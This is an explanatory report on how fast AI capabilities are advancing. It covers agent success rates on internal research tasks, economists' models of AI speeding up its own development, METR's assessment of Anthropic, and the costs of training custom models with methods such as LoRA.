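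Test gains have not been confined to work that a computer can mark. For OpenAI's GDPval test, from autumn 2025, experienced professionals helped to write tasks from 44 occupations, and experts compared each model's work with a person's without knowing which was which. The win rate of OpenAI's models rose from roughly 10% to 35% in a year, according to Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*. But every task came with the documents and instructions it needed, and models did less well in jobs that involve working out what a client really wants.

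### What agents do for OpenAI's researchers

Better evidence comes from the tasks people give agents in their daily work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) reports how often agents completed tasks from the company's researchers on their own. Between March and October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight hours.

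OpenAI had described an earlier version of its method in September, in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026). An AI classifier judged whether the agent had succeeded, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by an estimate of how long a person would need, whereas METR times people on most of its tasks. OpenAI also dropped tasks whose outcome was unclear, which could considerably distort the success rate. Suppose that out of 100 tasks, agents clearly succeed at 32 and clearly fail at 38, with 30 unclear. The published success rate would be 46%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 32% to 62%.

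In the September data, researchers had also stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. The classifier may also miss errors, since work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct, as TechRadar noted in *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

The success rate depends heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of requests to monitor a training run, but only 35% of requests to launch one and 25% of requests to write code for inference (running a finished model for its users). *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, also gives success rates of 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building the environments in which models train.

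The overall rate can therefore rise without any improvement in the agents, because researchers give them more of the work they are good at. If researchers went from asking only for inference code to asking for monitoring 39% of the time, the success rate would rise from 25% to 46% at the rates above. OpenAI warns that a change in the mix of tasks may explain part of its gains. This is plausible, since technical help and monitoring runs were among the uses that had grown most between January and September in its data. But researchers had also begun to delegate longer and higher-level tasks, which would tend to lower the success rate. The published figures don't separate these effects, so the doubling from 23% to 46% is only a rough measure of how much the agents improved.

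Google has published less. Its agents handled 11.9% of proposed code changes from start to finish in September, up from 7.5% in April, according to iXBT's *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026). The other 88% still needed human edits. Gemini 4 Argon solved only about half the tasks in an internal Google test.

### Minutes at work, hours on tests

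In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam uses the two companies' data to argue that tests greatly exaggerate what agents can do. He puts the time horizon at 80% reliability at about 16 minutes for OpenAI's internal work and nine minutes for Google's. Estimates based on the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's tasks are roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times longer.

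Part of the gap comes from whose working time is used to measure a task's length. METR's contractors are skilled programmers who are new to the code, and an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. If an agent fixed a fault that would take an OpenAI engineer half an hour but a newcomer five hours, METR would count it as a five-hour task and OpenAI might count it as a half-hour one. A full tenfold difference would reduce the two gaps to 3.3 and 4.1. This assumes that OpenAI and Google have their own specialists in mind when they estimate a task's length.

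Vague or impossible requests can explain more of the gap between test results and real work. METR makes sure its tasks can be solved, but a researcher may ask for something that can't be done, or the agent's tools may break. Even a small share of such tasks can greatly shorten an agent's 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. Suppose an agent's 50% horizon is 16 hours on workable tasks, and its odds of success halve whenever task length doubles. Its 80% horizon on those tasks is 4 hours, but if 10% of tasks at every length are impossible, its 80% horizon across all tasks is only 2 hours.

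| Share of requests that nobody could complete | Measured 50% horizon | Measured 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 hours | 4 hours |
| 10% | 12.8 hours | 2 hours |
| 15% | 11.2 hours | 1 hour |
| 20% | 9.6 hours | zero |

With 20% of requests impossible, even a perfect agent could complete no more than 80% of them. Naam raised the OpenAI figure to allow for impossible requests and broken tools, and found that the overall conclusions changed little. But the right adjustment is uncertain, and changing it by a few percentage points can double or halve the result.

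The gap is much smaller at 50% reliability. Applying METR's formula to OpenAI's two success rates for October gives a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours, if the typical tasks in the two groups take 2.8 and 5.7 hours. METR's November estimate of 27 hours is 12 times as long, but expert timings alone could account for most of that difference.

Even so, a 27-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can do half of any employee's three-day tasks. Naam is right that someone planning around an agent should expect far less. The difference between minutes and hours affects how much a manager can delegate today, but it doesn't show whether progress has stalled.

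### A constant gap and a widening one

A constant gap, like a constant error in METR's human times, doesn't change the doubling time. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so at METR's current pace the horizon at work would trail the horizon on tests by about 18 months. METR's original paper, now titled *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), similarly argued that its forecast of agents doing days or weeks of work within a decade would hold even if the horizons were off by a factor of ten.

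Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is widening. At 80% reliability, the horizon for OpenAI's internal work grew far more slowly between June and October than test-based projections implied. Applying METR's formula to OpenAI's published rates for March and October gives a similar result, but only at high reliability.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon at OpenAI | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6 times |
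| 80% horizon at OpenAI | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |
| METR's trend over seven months | – | – | 3.8 times |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, which is slower than METR's 3.6 months but faster than its original seven. The 80% horizon barely changed, because agents improved more on the longer tasks than on the shorter ones. These figures are rough, especially the 80% horizon, which is extrapolated to tasks of about 15 minutes from tasks of two hours or more.

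This pattern could reflect a real lack of reliability, as agents might still make careless mistakes on easy tasks while getting better at hard ones. It could also come from vaguer requests, since people tend to explain less to an assistant they trust. In the earlier example, a rise in impossible requests from 10% to 15% would halve the 80% horizon, hiding a doubling in ability. OpenAI could help settle the question by running old and new models on the same sample of its researchers' requests.

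METR estimated that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing twice as fast as before, but warned that the underlying index consists of tasks that are easy to verify and may exaggerate the real improvement, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR also gave little weight to informal polls in which Anthropic employees said the latest model made them up to 12 times faster, because people answered quickly and one person's speedup is not the same as the company's.

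### Open problems in mathematics

Mathematics provides the strongest evidence that the gains are not just a product of the tests, because no model could have been trained on the solution to a problem that nobody had solved. Alpöge found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. OpenAI reports in *the work now within reach* that one of its internal models solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize Problem about the equations of fluid flow.

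These results are strong evidence that models learn more than how to pass exams. They are weaker evidence about ordinary work, because an open mathematical problem is in some ways an ideal task for AI. Mathematicians have already stated exactly what they want, the problem doesn't change while the model works on it, and a computer can often check the proof.

A very low success rate is also acceptable when answers are easy to check. If a model has a one in 1,000 chance of proving a theorem, 5,000 independent attempts give it a 99% chance of at least one proof, and the checking program discards the failures. A manager who received 5,000 versions of a business plan, one or two of them excellent, would be no better off. The mathematical results therefore show that models can sometimes do extremely difficult work, but most jobs require people to do fairly difficult work nearly every time.

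Programming lies in between, because tests can catch many errors but not all bad decisions. One Useful Thing reports that in a trial by Epoch AI, Claude Opus 4.7 worked alone for 14 hours and built a software package that would have taken engineers between 2 and 17 weeks, at a cost of $251. *Optimizing a 200,000-line Python codebase overnight with Gemini 4 Argon* (Weale, Yang and Biernat, 2026) describes a run at Google in which the model worked for 11 hours to speed up an existing program. The program had nearly 17,000 automatic tests, but people still reviewed the changes, accepting two and rejecting four. The two they kept cut the time to prepare a long session by about 40%, but the run was worthwhile only because people rejected the others.

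Research without a clear target is harder still. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* gave agents the main questions from two unpublished papers and thousands of dollars of computing credit to investigate them, and the agents fell short. Two papers are a small sample, but the test is closer to a researcher's job than a proof is, because the agents had to decide which ideas to pursue and it was not obvious what would count as success.

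### What a plateau in usefulness would look like

The time an agent saves depends on both its success rate and how long its work takes to check. Suppose a task takes a researcher T minutes, an agent succeeds with probability p, and checking takes c minutes. If a failed attempt is worthless, delegation saves pT − c minutes on average. For a three-hour task that takes 20 minutes to check, the rise in success from 23% to 46% triples the saving, from 21 minutes to 63. If checking takes an hour, the same rise turns a loss of 19 minutes into a gain of 23. A model can therefore improve for a long time before delegating to it saves any work, and then become useful quite suddenly.

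The person using the agent also affects these numbers. One Useful Thing cites a study of Claude Code in which software engineers succeeded at coding tasks about as often as people in other professions, but people who knew more about the task's subject did better. Experts can presumably write clearer requests and spot mistakes sooner, which raises p and lowers c. A firm might gain a good deal from an unchanged model as its staff learn what to ask for.

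If usefulness levelled off, pT − c would stop growing for work of a fixed kind and length, even as test scores rose. People would probably also stop giving agents more to do. But in October, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day at list prices, 62% more than in September. Of 28 researchers, 27 said they would rather have the latest internal model than a mid-career engineer with a model from 2024, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026). Heavy use is weaker evidence than it looks, because OpenAI pays for it and its staff have good reason to like its products.

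The data do not show a plateau at OpenAI or Google, though they cover only a few months at two companies that build AI and know how to use it. They suggest that progress has been uneven. People who check every result gained a lot between March and October, because agents completed more of the long tasks. A bank that wants a chatbot to settle disputed payments unsupervised needs well over 80% reliability. The evidence from OpenAI suggests that usefulness for this kind of unsupervised work grew much more slowly.

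## Whether AI can keep its own progress going: economists' models

OpenAI's researchers hand some of their work to agents, and part of that work helps make the company's next models. AI may therefore have a source of progress besides more chips, money and hiring. If this source were strong enough, models would keep improving even after those inputs stopped growing. Economists have studied similar questions for decades, because people have always used technology to improve technology.

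People usually call this idea recursive self-improvement, but they mean different things by it. In a research note for METR, the economists Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham found that some writers apply the term to any help AI gives to its own development, and others only to growth that keeps getting faster. Anthropic reserves it for AI that can design and develop its own successor, and says in *When AI builds itself* that that point has not yet been reached. Whitfill and Cunningham prefer to ask about self-sustaining acceleration, meaning progress would speed up even if the number of researchers and the amount of compute stayed fixed. Fully automating AI research doesn't guarantee this, because automated researchers can run out of easy ideas too.

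### Ideas get harder to find

Research in many fields needs more and more people to keep up the same pace. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues calculated in 2020 that the steady doubling of chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Jones had described the pattern in 1995 with an equation much like the one that Whitfill, Snodin and Becker later used to study a compute slowdown:

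dA/dt = L^λ A^(1−β)

A is again algorithmic efficiency, and L, the amount of research labour, replaces experimental compute. Economists often set λ below 1 because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. With λ = 0.5, a hundred times as many researchers would make progress only ten times as fast.

Each exponent in this equation is an elasticity, the percentage by which an output rises when one input rises by 1% and the others stay the same. If 1−β is 0.8, a technology that is 1% better yields 0.8% more new progress. Keeping the same percentage growth rate would take 1% more new progress, so growth slows unless more researchers join. Chip density doubled about 20 times in the period Bloom's group studied. If λ is 1, and 18 times the research kept the pace steady, then 18 = (2^20)^β, which makes β about 0.2 and the elasticity about 0.8.

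If the elasticity were above 1, growth would speed up without more researchers. Studies of farming, chips and AI algorithms have all estimated it to be below 1, according to Cunningham and colleagues.

AI could speed up progress without making ideas easier to find, because it adds to the supply of researchers. In *What if we could automate invention?*, Clancy imagines a civilisation where each step needs twice as many inventors as the last but also provides the energy to run ten times as many robot inventors. Each step then takes a fifth as long as the last. If the first takes a century, the next three take 20 years, four years and less than one. But if each step supplied only 1.5 times as many robots, the first three steps would take 100, 133 and 178 years, and progress would slow even though robots did all the inventing.

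### When the loop sustains itself

Cunningham's group added AI to Jones's equation. In their model, better algorithms make AI more capable even if training compute stays the same, and more capable AI helps to find better algorithms. The strength of this loop is the product of its two elasticities. Acceleration sustains itself when

(effect of past progress on new progress) + (effect of efficiency on capability × effect of capability on new progress) > 1

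Suppose the effect of past progress is 0.4, a 1% gain in efficiency raises capability by 0.8%, and each 1% gain in capability speeds up new progress by 0.5%. The loop then adds 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, for a total of 0.8, which is below the threshold of 1. If each 1% gain in capability sped up new progress by 1% instead, the loop would add 0.8 and the total would be 1.2, which is above the threshold.

The table shows both cases and the borderline one, assuming that the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months and that researchers and compute stay fixed. Each doubling takes 2^(1−E) times as long as the one before, where E is the total elasticity.

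| Total elasticity | 2nd doubling | 5th doubling | 10th doubling | Gain in efficiency after five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 14 months | 21 months | 42 months | 16-fold |
| 1.0 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 32-fold |
| 1.2 | 10 months | 7 months | 3 months | about 180-fold |

If the elasticities total 1.2, the doublings get shorter so quickly that an infinite number of them would fit into less than eight years. Cunningham and colleagues call this an intelligence explosion. In reality the elasticities are not fixed and would change long before then, and a total that was above 1 for a while would produce a growth spurt.

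When E is 0.8, progress fades slowly. Efficiency still improves 16-fold in the five years after every other input stops growing. While those inputs are still growing, even a loop too weak to sustain itself can make progress much faster, because the long-run growth rate of efficiency is proportional to 1/(1−E). The loop raises E from 0.4 to 0.8, which raises 1/(1−E) from 1.7 to 5, so the same growth in staff yields three times the growth in efficiency. AI could therefore double or triple a company's rate of progress without the loop being strong enough to sustain itself.

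### How strong the loop is now

To estimate the real threshold, Cunningham's group assumed that research effort (staff and compute) and algorithmic efficiency had both tripled each year. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), on which a threefold rise in efficiency adds about 7 points. For AI to replace the growth in staff and compute, those 7 points would have to triple research effort by themselves, so each point would have to raise it by about 15%.

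Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have been at the threshold if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 had made its research about 15% more productive.

Nobody has directly measured how much each point raises engineers' productivity, but the group made a rough estimate from a longer period. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI sped up engineers at all. In a spring 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is a gain of about 9% a point, since the sixteenth root of 4 is about 1.09. A gain of 15% a point would have made them more than nine times as productive.

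Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, the figure means Anthropic would be just as happy to give up AI entirely if its technical staff could instead do four hours' work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. The article describes this as very unlikely. Even if staff did become four times as productive, research effort would rise less than fourfold, because research also needs compute.

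The return may also have risen recently, which an average over 16 points wouldn't show. If the first eight points had made staff only 20% more productive and the last eight had accounted for the rest of the fourfold gain, the recent return would be 16% a point, just over the threshold. The group believes that the return has been increasing and doesn't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

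Other evidence on productivity is mixed. Technical workers surveyed by METR (2026) estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable a year later. With AI capability rising about 14 ECI points a year, that increase is roughly 3% per point. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew of earlier studies in which people had overestimated how much AI helped them.

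Anthropic's engineers also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did from 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that this implies researchers were more than twice as productive, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, though some of his colleagues disagree. Research output grows less than code output because the other parts of the job limit it. If code and everything else counted equally in a geometric average, and only code had increased, output would have risen by a factor of about 2.8, the square root of 8.

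The return can also be estimated from budgets. If a company spends its research money sensibly, an input's share of the budget roughly equals its elasticity. When 10% of the budget goes on running agents, 1% more agent work adds about 0.1% to research effort. Cunningham's group cites estimates, now several years old, which imply that one ECI point has the same effect as running 15% to 30% more agents. At a 10% share, a point would raise research effort by only 1.5% to 3%. For a point to raise it by 15%, running agents would have to take up at least half the budget.

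No company publishes this share, but it is probably rising fast. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents internally had grown 100-fold in six months. That share must have started below 1% to grow that much.

Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. The rough calculation by Cunningham's group implies a factor of about 1.7. Different beliefs about how much AI raises productivity could account for the whole gap. If 16 ECI points had made Anthropic's staff 1.5 times as productive instead of four times, productivity would have risen by 2.6% per point, and the loop would have to be about six times stronger.

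The 15% threshold is uncertain because estimates of algorithmic efficiency differ widely. If efficiency had grown 2.5-fold a year and all else stayed the same, the threshold would be about 18%. With tenfold growth, which is Anson Ho's guess, it would be about 7%, and even a return of 9% would be enough. Research effort may also have grown faster than the group assumed, which would raise the threshold. The calculation is useful mainly for identifying what companies would have to measure, since it can't establish whether their returns exceed the threshold.

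### METR's study of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, is the best evidence from inside a company. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 key staff. On Anthropic's own version of the ECI, the company's models improved 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

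According to Infobae, METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI but called that number very uncertain. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI accounted for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI's help would have been about 1.2. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mostly sped up research by assisting people and had made few fully autonomous contributions so far. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

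The estimate depends partly on models the public has never seen. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October. These internal models make it hard to argue that capability jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise progressed at its old pace. Mowshowitz notes that one could argue this from the public models alone. An earlier estimate, in Anthropic's documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5, was 1.7.

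Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact the report and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the decision in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, but accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to verify. METR's researchers also disagreed among themselves on some points, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

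METR warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate any later speed-up. Before the study, Todd suggested that Anthropic was behind on the ECI and might simply have caught up. A company can progress faster for a while by adopting its rivals' methods, but that gain ends once it catches up.

### Better AI or more spending

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Some sceptics think spending on compute explains much of it anyway. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, whose author works at OpenAI, points out that besides training models, Anthropic uses compute to run agents that write software, design experiments and produce training data. Every leading company has increased this kind of compute enormously since METR's baseline period. Other critics observed that Anthropic's spending on compute seemed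 to be growing even faster than its models' capabilities.

This account is compatible with METR's 80%. If Anthropic pays for ten times as much agent work and its research speeds up, both AI and the extra spending have caused the acceleration. The distinction matters when spending levels off. In the model, the loop's strength depends on how much research effort rises when AI improves but the amount of AI labour stays the same. Running more copies of the same AI is an extra input, like hiring people, and the gain from it stops growing once the company can't afford more copies.

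The doubling at Anthropic doesn't show whether the loop is over the threshold, because a loop too weak to sustain itself could also produce a doubling. At 9% a point, the loop has 60% of the strength it needs. If research staff and budgets kept growing as before, it would eventually make algorithmic progress 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5 times as fast as without AI's help. If Naam is right that the loop has only a tenth to a fifth of the necessary strength, the same formula gives a gain of 11% to 25%. More spending, or a one-off benefit from adopting coding agents, would then have to explain most of what METR found.

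Better models also earn more revenue or attract more investment, which pays for more compute, which makes better models. Cunningham and colleagues show that the strengths of the research loop and these economic loops can be added together. For example, a research loop of 0.6 and economic loops of 0.5 would together exceed 1. They didn't estimate the economic loops, partly because these take longer to work. The money must first be turned into chips and data centres, and local opposition can stop data centres from being built. At least 20 American data-centre projects were cancelled in the first three months of 2026.

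So far the economic loop is much stronger for AI companies than for the wider economy. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that the group cites, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the previous three years.

### What could hold AI researchers back

A thousand AI researchers are of limited use if they have to wait for computers to test their ideas. How much this matters depends on whether research labour and experimental compute are substitutes or complements. If they are substitutes, more thinking can make up for fewer experiments, for instance by choosing them better. If they are strict complements, like cars and drivers, ten times as many researchers with the same compute would achieve no more than before.

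Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to settle the question in 2025 with data on staff and compute at leading AI companies. They found that staff and compute were substitutes in one version of their analysis, but complements in another that allowed for the growing size of experiments near the frontier. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. The answer depends on whether small experiments reliably predict how a method will work in a large model. If they don't, every test needs more compute as frontier models grow, and a fixed stock of chips supports fewer tests each year.

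Companies could measure how much researchers and compute each contribute to progress by randomly giving some teams extra researchers and others extra compute. That would be expensive, so Cunningham's group suggests asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both. METR saw no sign that a lack of compute or data would stop Anthropic's progress in the next 12 months. But it has little confidence in that conclusion, and its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the study.

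Gundlach and colleagues' finding that better methods favour large runs matters here too. Cunningham's group describes an extreme case in which capability equals T multiplied by the smaller of A and T, where A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute. With T fixed at 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising A further has no effect. This limit is much harsher than the evidence supports, but it shows how AI could keep discovering better algorithms without becoming more capable itself.

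AI could also speed up one part of the work and leave another untouched. Suppose training has two stages that each use half the compute, and agents can improve only one of them. Making that stage ten times as efficient cuts the total compute from 100 units to 55, and making it a hundred times as efficient cuts it only to 50.5. The overall gain stays below a factor of two until a person or an agent improves the other stage.

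Some of the untouched work may involve judgement about which questions to pursue. When Anthropic compared its models with human researchers on such decisions, its 2025 models beat the researchers half the time, and Mythos Preview beat them 64% of the time in April 2026. Judgement is therefore unlikely to be a permanent limit, at least where someone can check afterwards which decision was better. Other tasks have little to do with algorithms. Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* gives the example of negotiating for a collection of scientific papers that nobody has digitised.

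Agents can work in parallel, but many copies of a model tend to have the same ideas. The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of error as fast as possible, gives some evidence on how quickly agents run out of new ideas. After interviewing contributors, METR estimated that human labour cost about $2,500 for each 1% cut in training time. Agents found their first improvements cheaply, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending on the agents and the computers for their experiments.

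METR defines the expenditure horizon as the budget at which agents and people achieve the same speed-up. Suppose an agent finds a 1% speed-up for $500 and gets stuck at 1.2% however much more it spends. If people would need $3,000 to reach 1.2%, the agent's expenditure horizon is $3,000. On a smaller budget, the agent is the better choice. With $25,000, people would find a speed-up of about 10%, while the agent would still be at 1.2%.

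The agents' curve comes from one run on one small problem, so it is weak evidence about research at large companies. If the pattern is general, buying more agent work from the same model soon stops helping. The loop would then depend on each new model finding improvements that the last one missed. Measuring the expenditure horizon of successive models would be far more informative than one run. If the horizon rose from $3,000 to $30,000 and then $300,000, the levelling-off within each run would matter much less.

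A self-sustaining acceleration could also be limited to a few skills, with AI improving more slowly at most jobs. The loop needs only the skills that improve AI, such as writing fast code and running experiments with a measurable result. Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration in such narrow capabilities is more likely in the near term than one across all capabilities. AI might then improve quickly at mathematics and software but slowly at handling a bank's disputed payments. The gap could close quickly if the narrow system discovered something like a way for models to learn a new job from very few examples.

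## Ways to make a custom model and what they cost

Current models don't reliably learn a complicated job from a few examples, so a bank that wants a model to settle disputed payments in the bank's own way has to write detailed instructions for a general model or train one itself. To test the forecast that anyone will be able to make a custom model, we have to define how easy training must be.

Making a custom model is trivially easy if a person with no training in machine learning can use their own examples to get, within a day and for a few hundred dollars at most, a model that beats a well-instructed general model at their task. Beating the general model is the hardest condition to meet. A training program nearly always produces a model of some kind, but the person could have rented a good one without training anything.

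The cost of a custom model includes both compute and people's work. Someone has to know how to choose a method and notice when it has gone wrong. Someone also has to collect the data, check that the new model is better than the alternative, and redo the work when the facts or the base model change. These costs change at different rates, and compute has become by far the smallest of them for small jobs.

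### Instructions and retrieval

Most people who customise AI never change the model's parameters. They write instructions for a general model, or connect it to their files through retrieval, in which software finds passages relevant to a question and adds them to the model's input. Anyone who can write a clear memo can write the instructions, and many chatbots handle retrieval for uploaded documents.

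OpenAI's *Pricing* lists GPT-6 Astra at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Input that the model has recently processed costs $1 per million. If the bank's chatbot has 5,000 tokens of standing instructions, reads 2,000 tokens of new text for each question and writes a 300-token answer, each question costs 4 cents, or 1.6 cents with the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Private reasoning costs extra, because OpenAI bills it as output. When the bank's policy changes, an employee updates the chatbot by editing a document.

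This approach works poorly when the model has to learn something unfamiliar. Lorica (2026), in *What I learned from companies training their own models*, describes C3 AI, a business software company whose programming system does not appear in public training data. With retrieval alone, models passed 11% of the company's coding tests. Adding agents and tools raised frontier models' pass rate to about 60%, but each response took roughly two minutes.

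### Low-rank fine-tuning

Fine-tuning changes the parameters, and the cheapest common way to do it is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Edward Hu and colleagues at Microsoft introduced in 2021. Most of a model's parameters sit in large grids of numbers called matrices. LoRA leaves each original matrix W as it was and trains a small addition to it:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16,777,216 numbers. B has 4,096 rows but only r columns, and A has r rows and 4,096 columns, so multiplying B by A gives a grid the same size as W. The developer chooses r, which is called the rank. With r = 16, A and B contain 65,536 numbers each. Training then adjusts 131,072 numbers instead of the 16.8 million in W, about 0.8% as many.

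Using fewer numbers limits what the addition can express. With rank r = 1, the column (1, 2, 3) and the row (2, 0, 1) multiply to give a grid with the rows (2, 0, 1), (4, 0, 2) and (6, 0, 3). Six numbers fill nine places, but every row is a multiple of (2, 0, 1), which isn't true of most grids. At rank 16, the addition is the sum of sixteen such grids. This is often enough, because a model that already writes good English needs only a fairly simple change to answer in a bank's style.

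John Schulman and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, which sells LoRA training, found in 2025 that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized sets of examples but fell behind on sets that exceeded the capacity of its added weights. It also matched full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning, where the model learns from a score, which carries much less information than a written answer.

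LoRA needs far fewer chips than full fine-tuning because training takes extra memory for every number it adjusts, and LoRA adjusts far fewer numbers. A provider can also load one copy of a base model and add a separate LoRA for each customer, which makes it practical for customers to share expensive machines.

### A small job on Tinker

To train a model with Thinking Machines Lab's Tinker service, the customer writes a short program around four functions. `forward_backward` runs the model on a batch of examples, measures its error and calculates which way to adjust each trainable number. `optim_step` makes the adjustments. After repeating these two steps for all the examples, the program calls `save_state` to store the result and `sample` to have the new model answer some test questions.

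Suppose the bank has 5,000 past conversations about disputed payments that its staff handled well, averaging 1,000 tokens each. Training on each conversation three times takes 15 million tokens. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *Models & Pricing*, training Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight model with 9 billion parameters, costs $1.463 per million tokens. The job therefore costs about $22, and ten attempts with different settings would cost about $220.

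Larger models can be cheap to train. Many use a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only part of the model, and Tinker's prices depend on the size of that part. Inkling 2 Small has 594 billion parameters but uses 17 billion per token, so the bank could train it for $22.50. The same job on Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open-weight model, would cost $480.

Renting chips directly can be cheaper still. Huynh (2026), in *Tinker Model Pricing*, estimated that Tinker costs roughly two to four times as much as raw computing time for small models, though Huynh was writing for a competitor of Tinker. But people who rent their own chips also pay for idle time and must handle crashes themselves.

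The $22 job easily meets the test's limit on money, and the training should fit within a day. Whether it meets the skill requirement is less clear. Anyone has been able to sign up since the waiting list ended in December 2025, according to Thinking Machines Lab's post *Tinker* (2025). But the first users were AI researchers who already knew how to train models and wanted to avoid managing chips, and a customer still needs a program. An AI agent might write that program. In a company demonstration covered in 智东西's *前OpenAI CTO推新模型，让用户自己训AI！创企估值被曝冲刺2600亿* (2026), Inkling 2 Small fine-tuned a smaller model by itself in 4 hours 17 minutes for $426.

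Choosing the right training method also takes skill. In a comparison that Thinking Machines Lab published, a small Qwen model used tools correctly 42.9% of the time before training and 63.2% after ordinary training on examples. A newer method from researchers at MIT, in which expert examples guide the model as it learns from its own responses, reached 70.6%. A beginner who knew only the ordinary method would have missed more than a quarter of the possible improvement.

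### Data, checking and upkeep

The bank may already have its 5,000 conversations on record, though someone has to remove personal details and bad answers. A firm without such records has to create the examples. If an expert takes three minutes to write each one, 5,000 examples take 250 hours. At $40 an hour, that costs $10,000, about 450 times as much as the training.

It is hard to check whether a custom model is better than a general one, because a small difference in test scores can easily be luck. Suppose the general model answers 85% of test questions properly and the custom model answers 90%. With 200 questions, that five-point gap is only about 1.5 times its standard error (the typical size of a chance difference), so the test would often be inconclusive. With 500 questions, it is about 2.4 times, which is fairly convincing. But testing both models on 500 questions produces 1,000 answers,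 which would take one person about 17 hours to mark at a minute each.

So marking alone can exceed the one-day limit unless a program can do it. The test is much easier to meet for sorting complaints into known categories, where each example has a correct answer, than for writing tactful letters. The checks also have to cover abilities outside the chosen task. Thomson Reuters, which publishes legal and tax information, told Lorica that simple LoRA fine-tuning had improved its models on the chosen tasks but made them worse at other things.

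The bank also has to pay to run the model once it is in use. Tinker's service for running finished models is still in beta and covers only Thinking Machines Lab's own Inkling models, so the bank might have to run its model elsewhere. Renting one chip at $3 an hour costs about $2,200 a month, a hundred times as much as the training, although a provider that shares chips between customers can charge less.

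Providers also retire base models. Thinking Machines Lab retired 19 of them from Tinker on 12 June 2026, including Kimi K2 Thinking, which it had added exactly six months earlier. A customer who has downloaded the trained addition can still run it with the base model's open weights, but can't continue training it on Tinker.

Customers who fine-tune closed models have less protection. OpenAI stopped accepting new fine-tuning customers on 7 May 2026, and existing customers can't start new jobs from 6 January 2027. When OpenAI shuts down a model, it also shuts down the fine-tuned versions. A firm that fine-tuned GPT-4.1 will therefore lose its model on 14 January 2027, eight days after it loses the ability to train a replacement at OpenAI.

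OpenAI's fine-tuning service had been one of the easiest for beginners, who could upload a file of examples through a web page. Its closure is some evidence that training is not getting steadily more accessible. Google and Anthropic still let business customers fine-tune some of their models, through Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock, according to the software company Tessl.

### Full fine-tuning

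Full fine-tuning adjusts every parameter. A formula from Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, gives a rough price:

cost = operations ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Training a 9-billion-parameter model on the bank's 15 million tokens takes 8.1 × 10^17 operations, at six operations per parameter per token. A chip with a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second and a utilisation of 25% (the fraction of peak speed it achieves in practice) would finish in under an hour and cost about $2.

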